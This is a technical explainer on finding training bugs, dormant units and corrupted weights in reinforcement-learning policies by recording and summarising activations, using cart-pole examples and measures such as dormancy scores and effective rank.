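# Finding training bugs and corrupted weights in neural policies by inspecting activations

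## Neural policies and the ways they break

A neural policy is a neural network that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The agent may be a simulated walking robot, a drone, a player in a video game or the controller of a building's cooling. Engineers usually train the network by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Most developers monitor training with a single plot, the reward curve, which shows how much reward the agent collects over time.

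The reward curve carries little information about the network itself. A developer can also record the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between observation and action, over many inputs. These recordings can expose bugs in the training code, parts of the network that have stopped working, misleading learned features and damaged weights, sometimes while the reward curve still looks fine.

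### A network that balances a pole

Cart-pole is a standard small test problem. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the agent has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. *Cart Pole* documents the version in Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks. Each observation is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of +1. An episode, or attempt, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so here it equals the number of steps the episode lasted, up to a maximum of 500.

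The policy for this task can be tiny. Stable-Baselines3's *Policy Networks*, a manual page of a popular training library, gives an example with four inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units each, and two outputs. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function f:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b)

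The result, h, is the unit's activation for that input. Units in the second hidden layer apply the same computation to the 32 activations of the first. Training changes this policy's 1,282 weights and biases, whereas the network computes new activations for every observation.

The example uses ReLU as its activation function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit has weight 10 on the pole's angle, weight 2 on its angular velocity, and zeros elsewhere. If the pole leans right by 0.05 radians and is tipping further at 0.1 radians per second, the sum and the activation are both 0.7. If the pole leans and tips left by the same amounts, the sum is −0.7 and the activation is zero. This unit therefore responds to a pole falling to the right, and its zero output the rest of the time is healthy. With a bias of −20, however, it would output zero in practically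 every state the agent meets. The return might not change, since the 31 other units in the layer could make up for it.

The other common choice is tanh, which squeezes any sum into the range between −1 and 1. It is the default for hidden layers in the reinforcement-learning library of Ray, a framework for distributed computing. Several algorithms in Stable-Baselines3 also apply it to the output to keep continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, within bounds. A tanh unit can get stuck near −1 or 1, rather than at zero like a ReLU unit. Since tanh(3) is already 0.995, a unit whose sums stay large outputs nearly the same number even when its inputs change.

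In cart-pole, the policy converts the last layer's two outputs into probabilities of pushing the cart left or right. For instance, outputs of 1.2 and 0.2 give probabilities of 73% and 27%. During training, the agent samples its action from these probabilities.

The manual's example contains a second network of the same shape with a single output. This is the critic, and the policy is the actor when the two appear as a pair. The critic estimates how much future reward follows from a state, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a pole that never falls has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After each step the training program computes

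δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) the critic's estimate before the step and V(s′) its estimate after. A positive δ means that things turned out better than the critic had predicted, so the program raises the probability of the action just taken. Once training ends, the agent can act without the critic. During training, however, a broken critic spoils every update to the policy, so both networks are worth recording. Some algorithms do without an actor altogether. In DQN (deep Q-network), one network estimates the future reward of each available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

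Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, trained an actor and a critic on pole balancing, with and without a hidden layer. By the end of training, the agent with a hidden layer averaged 120,000 steps per attempt, while the agent without one averaged about 16, compared with 12 for random pushing. The critic in particular needed hidden units, because no weighted sum of the four observations can represent how close the pole is to falling on either side.

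This differs from training on a fixed dataset. An image classifier learns from pictures with known labels, but nobody knows the correct push for each position of the pole, so Anderson could not use ordinary supervised learning for the actor. The agent has to produce its own data, and the data change as it learns. For example, a policy that drops the pole within 20 steps yields few examples of a cart near the end of its track. The targets also change because the formula for δ contains the critic's own latest estimate. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, point out two practical consequences. The training loss, which normally falls as a classifier improves, need not follow the agent's performance. Results are also so noisy that developers usually have to repeat a run with several seeds (starting values for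 the random-number generator) before they can conclude anything.

### Three kinds of fault

Some faults are mistakes in the training code or its settings. Typical code errors in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include an off-by-one error that pairs the critic's last estimate with the wrong step, and ignoring the end of an episode when computing the critic's targets. In cart-pole, for example, the correct target contains no future reward when the pole falls. Code that ignores the end of the episode adds the value of the next observation, which shows an upright pole after the reset, so the target barely penalizes falling. Bad settings can do as much harm, such as an exploration rate (the share of random actions) that drops before the agent has tried much.

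In other cases the network degrades even though the code is correct. Units can become dormant, meaning that they contribute almost nothing to their layer, and a network that learned well early in training can lose its ability to learn from new data. These failures overlap with those caused by bad settings, since a learning rate that is too high can make units dormant.

Finally, something can alter the weights of a working network. Weights are stored in memory or in a file, and the Stable-Baselines3 example saves the cart-pole agent to disk, deletes it from memory and loads it again. A hardware error can flip a bit in one weight, a conversion between file formats can scramble a layer, and a person with access to the file can change it on purpose. If a good copy exists, the developer can restore it instead of retraining. A developer who mistakes the damage for a coding error may spend days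 searching the code.

Some failures don't fit these three. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned benchmark whose candidate malfunctions include a datacenter-cooling agent that learned in summer weather and runs in winter, and another whose temperature sensor reads 5°C too high. In both cases the network still computes what it learned to, and the problem is in its inputs.

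### Why the return is a weak diagnostic

Many of these faults raise no error message. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which stop a program or throw an exception, from silent bugs, which leave no obvious symptom. It also explains that silent bugs are hard to catch automatically because the correct result depends on the function and its input, so there is no general test of correctness. In reinforcement learning, developers tend to use the return as that test.

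A high return does not rule out a fault. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the return fails to reveal one. They trained policies on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, two kinds of locomotion, and pushing an object with a robot arm. They injected faults such as stale observations, swapped actions, zeroed rewards and false episode ends into the data passing between the simulator and the training program. The faults changed anything from a single value to every value. They then checked whether the return had improved by a set amount and whether the final return lay within three standard deviations of ten fault-free runs.

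When some values were still correct, the improvement check caught at most 10% of faulty runs, and the comparison with fault-free runs caught at most 21%. When every value was wrong, the improvement check still caught only 33% to 48%, depending on the task. Ordinary randomness between runs explains much of the low detection rate. On HalfCheetah, one of the locomotion tasks, changing a single value shifted the final return by a median of 85, while the final returns of fault-free runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 146.

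When Gou and Lu introduced a fault that replaced every reward with zero, the learning curve looked perfect on the pendulum and robot-arm tasks, where rewards are penalties and zero is the best possible return. The pendulum policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a broken environment can also produce a beautiful learning curve if the reward accidentally contains information about the future.

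A training fault does not always produce a bad policy. Gou and Lu tested the final policies in a clean environment, and of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both curve checks, 723 scored within three standard deviations of the fault-free runs or better. That is reassuring for someone who only wants a working pendulum controller, but less so for a researcher comparing two algorithms, because a reward or logging fault in one arm of the comparison would look like a difference between methods. The tasks were also easy, with frequent rewards and no camera images, and Gou and Lu do not claim that the result carries over to sparse rewards or real robots.

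A low return is also hard to interpret, because different faults can produce the same number. A cart-pole agent might stall at 180 because exploration ended too early, half the hidden units went silent, or a bad file conversion damaged a layer. Rajan and colleagues ran into this ambiguity while working on *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of toy environments for debugging. A DQN agent did worse as rewards became rarer, and they traced this to a settings problem, a fixed exploration schedule. In another experiment, Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, learned nothing on Atari games where plain DQN did learn. They removed Rainbow's additions one at a time and found that noisy nets were broken in the version of Ray they were using.

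A policy can fail without a training bug or corrupted weights. *Understanding RL Vision*, an analysis of an agent in a platform game, attributes many of the agent's failures to its lack of memory. For example, the agent moves into the path of a buzzsaw that an enemy has briefly hidden from view. Unlucky draws from the policy's action probabilities often contribute too. A single bad episode or seed is therefore weak evidence of a defect.

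Reading the code does not reliably reveal training bugs. Bouchoucha and colleagues planted five faults in a small cart-pole program, including poor initial weights and an exploration rate that fell too fast, and gave 15 practitioners a quarter of an hour to diagnose them by hand. The program ran without crashing, and the researchers had marked where the faults were. The participants diagnosed 0.87 of the five faults on average, and six of them diagnosed none. They could probably have diagnosed more in a full working day.

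### What activations add

An anomaly in the activations occurs in a particular layer, and often in a single unit. Recording activations requires only the network and a set of inputs, with no reward signal, so a developer can also do it with a policy loaded from a file. Activations can also reveal differences between policies with the same return. For example, two cart-pole agents may both score 500, though all 64 hidden units respond to the pole in one and only 20 do in the other.

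Those 20 are not necessarily a problem. Anderson plotted the output of his hidden units across the states of the pole and found that some were nearly constant, even though the system balanced the pole very well. One unit in the actor had learned a clear feature, but by the end of training it had no significant effect on the action probabilities. He suspected that it had helped early on, until direct connections from input to output replaced it. A plot of activations would make that unit look important. One has to check its outgoing weights, or switch it off and watch what the policy does, to find out that it no longer is.

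Some faults leave no trace in the network. When Gou and Lu corrupted only the trainer's log of returns, the final weights were byte-for-byte identical to those of the fault-free run, and identical weights give identical activations on the same inputs. For faults in the data passing between simulator and trainer, they used a much simpler method than inspecting activations. They kept a record on each side and compared the two step by step. This caught every injected fault on the three tasks where they tried it, and on the pendulum it added a median of 3% to training time. Comparing records is probably the right first check for anyone who suspects a fault in that part of the system.

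An abnormal activation does not show what caused it. Bouchoucha and colleagues make this point about fluctuating randomness in an agent's actions, which signals unstable learning but doesn't show where the instability comes from. The same is true of a silent unit, which may result from bad initial weights, an excessive learning rate or a corrupted bias.

It is still unclear how much internal evidence helps with repairs. Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark that would give a coding agent a broken policy, with or without an explanation tool, and score how well the repaired policy performs, but they have not yet run it. The earlier work they review has mixed results. In one study, 90% of people who saw altered game states generated to explain a Space Invaders agent identified that it could not see its own ship, up from 57%. In an auditing study on language models, most methods that used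 the model's internals did no better than prompting the model on the same budget.

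## Recording and summarising activations over many inputs

One observation reveals little about a unit. When the pole tips left, the healthy unit from the cart-pole example and its copy with a bias of −20 both output zero, and only inputs in which the pole tips right can tell them apart. Developers therefore record activations on hundreds or thousands of inputs and reduce the recordings to a few numbers per unit or per layer:

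1. Choose a probe set, a fixed collection of inputs. A policy needs only observations, while a critic that scores actions needs an action with each observation.
2. Freeze the network, so that no training update changes its weights, and run it on every input.
3. Store each layer's activations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit.
4. Compute summaries of each column, such as how often the unit is active, and of the matrix as a whole.
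5. Compare the summaries with a reference, such as an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the same run.

### Choosing the inputs

The obvious source of inputs is the agent's own recent episodes. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, took most of their measurements this way in their study of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular algorithm that trains an actor and a critic. States from these episodes show which units are active in normal operation. However, a good cart-pole policy keeps the pole nearly upright, so its episodes contain hardly any states with the pole at 10 degrees. A unit that responds only to a steep lean would look dead, even if the policy depends on it after a hard push. Using each policy's own episodes also complicates comparisons, because a damaged policy visits different states from a healthy one, and a difference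 in activations may come from the states as well as the weights.

A replay buffer offers more variety. It stores the past experience from which algorithms such as DQN draw their training batches. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sampled state-action pairs at random from the buffer, or from the fixed dataset when the agent trained without collecting new data. The buffer still holds states from the agent's early attempts, which helps in finding units that respond when the agent is in trouble. However, a useless unit can look healthy if it is active only in states that the current policy never reaches. If the simulator delivers stale observations, as in one of Gou and Lu's experiments, the buffer stores them, and a probe set drawn from it will contain them too. PPO doesn't keep a replay buffer, and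 a policy loaded from a file usually comes without one.

Random play needs neither a trained agent nor its data, so a developer can give every policy the same inputs. But random actions seldom reach states that require skill. In cart-pole, random pushes make the pole fall so soon that the cart has little time to reach the end of its track. In a video game, a random player may never get past the first level.

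A developer can also deliberately collect rare states, either from recorded failures or by setting the simulator by hand, for example with the pole at 11 degrees and the cart 2.3 units from the centre. These inputs can activate units that stay inactive in ordinary episodes. But the share of these inputs that activate a unit depends on which states the developer chose, so it doesn't measure how often the unit is active in use. Some hand-set states never occur in practice, and strange activations on them are weak evidence of a fault because training never covered those states.

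For a trained policy, the best default is probably to record activations on states from its own episodes and on a separate set of rare states. It's important to keep the two sets apart in the results. If a unit is silent on 1,900 ordinary states and active on all 100 rare ones, its pooled activation rate is 5%, which makes it look nearly useless. The separate rates of 0% and 100% suggest that it is specialised.

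Using the same inputs at every checkpoint during training ensures that any change in the activations comes from the weights. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) monitored the critics of simulated robots on a held-out batch of 2,048 state-action pairs. But a fixed probe set can become outdated. *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for networks that lose their ability to learn, includes a series of video-game tasks in which the level changes every 2 million steps. A probe set from the first level would contain no states from later ones, so the developer would also need fresh states.

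### From observations to a matrix

The developer can feed stored observations through a policy without memory in any order, because its hidden activations depend only on the current observation. If the policy has memory, its activations also depend on earlier inputs, so the developer has to replay whole sequences in order. The inputs need the same preprocessing as in training. If the training program rescaled observations with a running average, the developer must load that average and stop it from updating. The developer must also turn off dropout, which switches off random units during training.

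Most deep-learning libraries give access to activations through hooks, which are functions that run automatically before or after a computation. *TFCheck* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) uses hooks to add automatic checks to TensorFlow training programs. It also fixes the random seeds and can turn off parallel computation. Parallel threads may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and since computers round after each addition, the sums can differ slightly. These differences build up during training. They stay tiny when the weights are frozen, but they can still prevent an exact comparison of two recordings.

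TFCheck checks units while training continues, rather than on a frozen network. It keeps a buffer of each unit's latest outputs and flags the unit as dead if nearly all of them are at or near zero. This avoids a separate pass over a probe set, but the weights change between entries, so the buffer mixes outputs from several versions of the network.

The result for each layer is a matrix with N rows, one per input, and D columns, one per unit. For a 32-unit layer of the cart-pole policy and 2,048 observations, the matrix holds 65,536 numbers and takes about 260 kilobytes. Image-based policies need much more space because they usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at many positions in the picture. An 8×8 filter that moves in steps of 4 across an 84×84 picture has 20 positions in each direction, so 32 such filters produce 12,800 activations per picture.

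In a convolutional layer, the developer has to decide whether a unit is a whole filter, with its absolute activations averaged over all positions, or a single position in a filter's output. A filter that responds only to an object in one corner of the screen counts as an active unit under the first definition, but nearly all of its positions count as dead units under the second. Two developers could therefore report very different numbers of dead units for the same network.

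Many studies record only the last hidden layer, whose activations they call features. Recording every hidden layer takes little extra effort and makes it easier to find where a problem starts. Storing the pre-activations, which are the sums that go into the activation function, also helps. A ReLU unit outputs zero whether its sum is −0.01 or −20, but a small change in the weights could revive it only if the sum is −0.01. Moalla and colleagues found that as units in a policy died, the overall size of the activations could stay stable while the pre-activations grew enormously.

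### Summaries of a single unit

Let hᵢ(xₙ) be the activation of unit i on input n. For a ReLU unit, the simplest summary is the fraction of inputs on which it is active:

aᵢ = (number of inputs with hᵢ(xₙ) > 0) / N

A unit with aᵢ = 0 is dead on this probe set. The variance measures how much the activation changes from one input to the next, where h̄ᵢ is the unit's mean activation:

vᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ (hᵢ(xₙ) − h̄ᵢ)²

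A third common summary compares a unit with the rest of its layer. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it to track how units stop working during training. Let mᵢ be the mean of the absolute activations |hᵢ(xₙ)| over the probe set. The dormancy score is

sᵢ = mᵢ / [(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_D) / D]

A unit is dormant at threshold τ (tau) if its score is τ or less. The paper uses thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1, a unit is dormant if its average absolute activation is at most a tenth of the layer's average.

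The table applies these formulas to a layer of four ReLU units on five states.

| Unit | Activations | Active fraction | Mean | Variance | Dormancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| D | 1, 3, 0, 4, 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.04 | 1.9 |

The four means add up to 4, so the layer's average is 1 and each unit's score equals its mean. Unit A is dead on these states. Unit B has the highest score, but its output is always 2, so it carries no information about the state. The developer could delete B and add a constant to the next layer's biases without changing any action on these five states. The developer can't detect this from the dormancy score, but can from B's variance, which is zero.

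Unit C is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025. Its output is small but changes with the state, and relative to its own mean it varies slightly more than D's. If a unit in the next layer gave C a weight of 50, C would add between 0 and 10 to that unit's input. Sokar and colleagues acknowledge that units with low activations could in theory affect what the network computes, though they expect a smaller effect than from units with high activations. None of these summaries measures a unit's effect on the action or its ability to learn. A developer can study the effect on the action by correlating units with actions, and there are gradient-based measures of the ability to learn.

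With the formula as written, the scores within a layer average 1, so they sum to the number of units, which is 4 in the example. The paper says instead that they sum to 1, a small inconsistency that matters to anyone implementing the score. The thresholds make sense only if the scores average 1. If the scores in a layer of 512 units summed to 1, at most nine could be above 0.1, and the other 503 or more would count as dormant however healthy the network was.

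A unit's score is relative to its layer's average, so it can change even when the unit's own activations do not. If D's activations grew tenfold, the layer's average would rise from 1 to about 5.3 and C's score would fall from 0.1 to 0.019, making C dormant even at τ = 0.025. Conversely, if a bad file conversion divided all of the layer's activations by 100, every score would stay the same, so the scores would not reveal the fault. In a layer where every unit is dead, the score is zero divided by zero, and the code has to handle this case separately. Moalla and colleagues saw this happen in the last hidden layer of PPO policies. The output then depended only on the final biases, so the policy gave the same action probabilities in every state.

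An absolute measure is therefore useful as well. *SimBa* (2024), which proposes an architecture for larger reinforcement-learning networks, reports the average feature norm. This is the square root of the sum of squared activations in each row of the matrix, averaged over all rows. For the four-unit layer the norm is about 2.97, and dividing all activations by 100 would reduce it to about 0.03. The norm also shows when activations are unusually large, which can precede numerical errors.

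Published percentages of dormant units are not always comparable because definitions of "dormant" differ. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) defines a dormant unit as one that is strictly inactive on every state in the measurement batch, which is a dead unit in this report's terms. In the example, only A is dormant by that definition, whereas both A and C are dormant with τ = 0.1.

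### Saturation in tanh units

The dormancy score is a poor guide to tanh units. A tanh unit that is stuck near 1 has a large average activation, so it scores well. A more suitable summary is the share of inputs on which the unit is close to either limit:

satᵢ = (number of inputs with |hᵢ(xₙ)| ≥ c) / N

where c is a cutoff such as 0.95. The result depends on the cutoff. To avoid choosing one, Ben Braiek and Khomh adopted a measure by Rakitianskaia and Engelbrecht. It divides the range of possible outputs into B equal bins, usually 10, and computes

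ρ = (Σ_b |ḡ_b| N_b) / (Σ_b N_b)

where N_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and ḡ_b is their average after rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. The measure approaches 1 as the unit saturates. It is about 0.5 if the outputs are spread evenly over the range, and lower if they cluster around zero. For tanh with 10 bins there is a shortcut. No bin contains both positive and negative outputs, so taking the absolute value of each bin's average loses nothing, and ρ is simply the mean absolute activation.

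Neither version distinguishes a stuck unit from one that switches between extremes. Suppose one tanh unit outputs 0.98 on every input, and another outputs 0.98 when the pole leans right and −0.98 when it leans left. Both have ρ = 0.98, but only the second distinguishes between states. Its variance is about 0.96 if both directions are equally common, while the stuck unit's variance is 0. Both units learn slowly because the slope of tanh at an output of ±0.98 is only 0.04, so small changes to their weights hardly affect their outputs. The stuck unit matters more to a developer checking whether a finished policy works, but both units matter to one who plans to continue training.

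### Effective rank

Summaries of single units do not show whether units duplicate each other. If the outputs of all 32 units in a layer match each other on every input, each unit can have normal activity and variance, yet the layer passes on no more information than one unit would. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the layer uses.

Each row of the activation matrix is a point in a space with one axis per unit. The matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_D, measure how far the points extend from the origin along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which they extend furthest. If the units all duplicate one another, the points lie on a line and only σ₁ is above zero.

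In Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), the definition turns the singular values into shares that add up to 1 and takes the exponential of their entropy:

pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σ_D)

erank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

For singular values of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is about 0.56, and the effective rank is e^0.56, or about 1.75. This is below 2 because the layer uses its two directions unequally. Singular values of 2 and 2 would give an effective rank of 2, and values of 4 and 0 would give 1. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, which is the number of singular values above zero.

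Kumar and colleagues use a different form, the smallest number of singular values that make up a set share of their sum:

srank = smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_D) ≥ 1 − δ

They set δ to 0.01, so the share is 99%. For singular values of 3 and 1, the larger one makes up only 75% of the sum, so this form gives 2. The result is always a whole number, which makes it easy to read but hides gradual changes. Moalla and colleagues square the singular values before summing them, which gives small directions less weight. A survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes effective rank as the number of dimensions that explain a set share of the variance, which fits the squared version. *SimBa* counts the singular values above a fixed threshold and calls the result stable rank.

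The choice can change the result considerably. The four-unit layer above has singular values of about 6.60, 2.16, 0.18 and 0. The entropy form gives 1.9, the 99% share of the sum gives 3, and the 99% share of the squares gives 2. These results differ mostly because of whether C's small contribution is counted. Moalla and colleagues tracked several versions and found that their values differed a lot but often rose and fell together, so it is safer to follow one version over time than to compare numbers from different papers.

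Unit B adds a direction to the matrix even though it never changes. If the developer subtracts each column's mean first, B's column becomes zero and the entropy form of effective rank drops from 1.9 to 1.2. Published formulas often use the raw matrix, so constant units can make a layer's effective rank higher than its usefulness suggests.

A dead unit adds only a column of zeros to the activation matrix, so a layer with many dead units cannot have a high rank. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found a strong correlation between the number of dead ReLU units and effective rank. A low rank does not necessarily mean that units are dead, because duplicated units also lower it. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) interprets a low effective rank as a sign that a few units could produce the layer's output. This is a helpful approximation,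 but the independent directions are usually mixtures of many units, so a 32-unit layer with an effective rank of 5 does not necessarily contain 27 units that can be safely deleted.

Low rank can also come from the inputs. The matrix cannot have a higher rank than its number of rows, so 64 inputs can show at most 64 directions in a layer of 512 units. In cart-pole, the pre-activations of the first hidden layer are weighted sums of four observations plus a bias, so their rank is at most 5 however many units the layer has. This limit does not apply after the ReLU. If the probe set contains only nearly upright poles, the rows will be similar and the effective rank will be low even in a healthy network.

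All the versions based on shares ignore the overall scale, as the dormancy score does. Roy and Vetterli prove that multiplying the whole matrix by any nonzero number leaves the effective rank unchanged, so it would also fail to reveal the bad file conversion that divides every activation by 100. *SimBa*'s count could detect it because its threshold is absolute.

### How many inputs are enough

A unit that is silent on every probe input may still fire on others. Suppose that it fires on a share p of all states. The probability that it stays silent on n independently chosen states is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the recording:

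p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a unit is silent on n inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fires on at most about 3/n of the states the developer drew those inputs from. This limit is 4.7% for the 64 inputs that Sokar and colleagues used to score units in DQN, 1.2% for the 256 they used with SAC (soft actor-critic), and 0.15% for a probe set of 2,048. The approximation is too loose for very small samples. For the five states on which Unit A was silent, it gives 60%, but the exact limit is 45%.

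A unit that fires at the 0.15% limit can still matter. It would fire about three times in four full cart-pole episodes of 500 steps each, and those could be the steps when the pole is about to fall.

The 3/n bound applies to one unit at a time. If 512 units each fired on exactly 3/n of states, about 26 would be silent on the probe set by chance. For a limit that holds for all 512 at once with 95% confidence, the bound rises to roughly 9.2/n, or 0.45% for 2,048 inputs. The same reasoning applies to training runs. When none of 32 runs on a simulated running task diverged, Bu and colleagues used a slightly more cautious formula to calculate an upper limit of 10.7% on the divergence rate.

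How much the sample size matters depends on the network. If many units each fired on only 1% of states, about half of them would be silent on any 64 inputs, but almost none would be silent on 2,048. Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant units with batches of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024 inputs, which suggests that such rarely active units did not distort the count much. Small batches therefore seem adequate for tracking the percentage, but this result doesn't show that each batch identified the same units. It seems wise to use a larger sample before deleting or resetting a particular unit.

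The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent, but successive states of an episode are not. A pole that leans right at one step almost always leans right at the next. As a rough guide, if the correlation between a unit's activity at neighbouring steps is r and fades steadily with distance, n successive steps give as much information about its average activity as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.95, 2,000 successive states are equivalent to only about 51 independent ones, and the limit for a silent unit rises from 0.15% to about 6%. A silent unit's output never changes, so its correlation can't be measured, and the developer has to estimate r from the observations or from other units. It is better to run many episodes from different starting positions and keep a few random states from each than to shuffle the states of one long episode, which doesn't help.

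A larger sample reduces only sampling error. Two thousand independent states from a policy that never lets the pole lean beyond 3 degrees give no information about what a unit does at 10 degrees.

### Choosing a reference

Few of these summaries have a value that is healthy in every network, so the developer needs something to compare them with. For example, with the 99% form of effective rank, Kumar and colleagues often found values of 20 to 100 in 512-unit layers after training on fixed Atari datasets, while Sokar and colleagues report about 449 out of 512 for DQN on one Atari game.

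An untrained copy of the network is easy to obtain but can be a misleading reference, because learning itself changes the activations. In one experiment by Bu and colleagues with a simulated runner, the critics' median effective rank was 414.8 before learning began and 120.3 at the first measurement afterwards. Compared with the untrained network, all of these runs would seem to have collapsed just as they started to learn. An earlier checkpoint of the same run, saved after this initial drop, is a better reference and allows a unit-by-unit comparison. Healthy runs with other seeds also show how much a summary normally varies, but individual units don't correspond across seeds, so the developer can compare only counts and distributions between these runs.

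It can also help to train a bad network on purpose. Weights & Biases' *Visualize Failure* does this with a small language model that learned to imitate Shakespeare. The tutorial compares a normal run with four others, which had a learning rate too high or too low, initial weights ten times too large, or the library's default initial weights. For each run, it plots the share of activations within 0.05 of zero and a histogram of activations over time. In the final layer, the share near zero was of little use, but the histograms were much more informative. The tutorial recommends concentrating on the layers that change most when the settings are deliberately poor. A developer could do the same with a policy as small as the one for cart-pole.

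## How units stop working during training

The cart-pole unit with a bias of −20 outputs zero in almost every state the agent meets. Training usually can't repair it, because a dead ReLU unit receives no updates.

### Why a dead unit stays dead

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. For a unit with the weighted sum z (bias included) and the activation h = f(z), the gradient for the weight wⱼ on a single input is

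∂L/∂wⱼ = (∂L/∂h) · f′(z) · xⱼ

where L is the loss. The first factor depends on the later layers, and xⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies. The middle factor, f′(z), is the slope of the activation function, which for a ReLU unit is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. In the earlier example of a pole falling to the right, the damaged unit's sum is 0.7 − 20 = −19.3. The slope is 0, so the gradient is 0 however bad the action was. The bias has the same gradient without the factor xⱼ, so it doesn't change either.

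If the sum is negative for every input in every batch, the incoming weights don't change. The outgoing weights don't change either, because their gradients have the unit's output h as a factor, and h is zero.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proves that a unit does not recover during training if its slope is zero on all the inputs it encounters. The proof does not depend on the loss, so a new task with the same inputs won't bring the unit back. The result holds only approximately for saturated tanh units, whose slope is never exactly zero.

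The theorem applies only while the unit stays off, and changes in earlier layers can turn it back on. Suppose a unit in the second layer computes 0.5h₁ − h₂ − 0.2, where h₁ and h₂ are activations from the first layer, and h₂ is always at least half of h₁. The unit is dead. If training then reduces h₂ because of gradients from other units, the sum can become positive and revive the unit, although none of its own weights have changed. This happens only by chance, because a dead unit passes no gradient back to the first layer. A unit in the first hidden layer can't be revived this way because its inputs are the observations, so it needs new states or different preprocessing.

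Some training methods also move weights when the gradient is zero. Adam, the optimiser that most of the agents below use, keeps a running average of past gradients, so the weights of a newly dead unit drift for a few more steps, usually in the direction that killed it. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026) add a penalty that keeps the weight vectors in a layer roughly at right angles to each other. When the active units' weights change, the penalty rotates those of the dead units too, which may make their sums positive again. They also point out that normalising the sums across a layer lets gradients from active units reach dead ones, though neither method is guaranteed to revive them.

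### Moving targets

Sokar and colleagues first described the build-up of inactive units in reinforcement learning as a general phenomenon. Most of their analysis used a threshold of τ = 0, so it counted dead units. The percentage of dead units rose steadily throughout training in DQN agents on Atari games. It also rose in the actors and critics of SAC agents that controlled four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

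By contrast, the number of dormant units fell when Sokar and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 10,000 pictures with fixed labels for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. When they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs, the number rose, with a sharp jump at each shuffle. The pictures were the same in both runs, so the changing labels must have caused the difference.

In reinforcement learning, both the targets and the inputs change. To separate their effects, researchers trained an agent on a fixed dataset of recorded play, so that its behaviour could no longer affect its data. Dormant units still accumulated, but their number fell when the researchers also replaced the targets with fixed random values. Changing targets look like the main cause, and changing inputs seem to matter much less. These experiments don't explain how a changing target pushes a unit's sums below zero.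 Each change in the target may make the errors large again, which leads to large weight changes.

Sokar and colleagues also varied how often DQN updates its network. DQN normally makes one training update for every four steps in the environment, a replay ratio of 0.25. As they raised the ratio to 0.5, 1 and 2, they found more dormant units and worse play. With a ratio of 1, cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its original value improved the scores and reduced the percentage of dormant units, but that percentage stayed high. Making the layers two or four times wider left the percentage about the same.

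The number of dormant units also rises when the code is correct, so a rise alone does not show that there is a bug. The replay ratio and learning rate affect how fast the number rises.

Most dormant units stayed dormant. Sokar and colleagues compared the currently dormant units with those that had been dormant earlier, and the overlap grew during training. They also permanently removed each unit as soon as it went dormant, which did not change the agents' scores. At τ = 0, removing a unit has no immediate effect because its output is always zero. But the agents did no worse later on either, so they did not depend on these units becoming active again.

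The zero slope of ReLU explains at most part of the dormancy. The researchers tried leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so every unit keeps a small gradient. This reduced the number of dormant units only slightly. The score itself may be part of the reason, because a leaky unit whose sums are always negative outputs only 1% of their size and can easily count as dormant at τ = 0.1 even though it is still learning.

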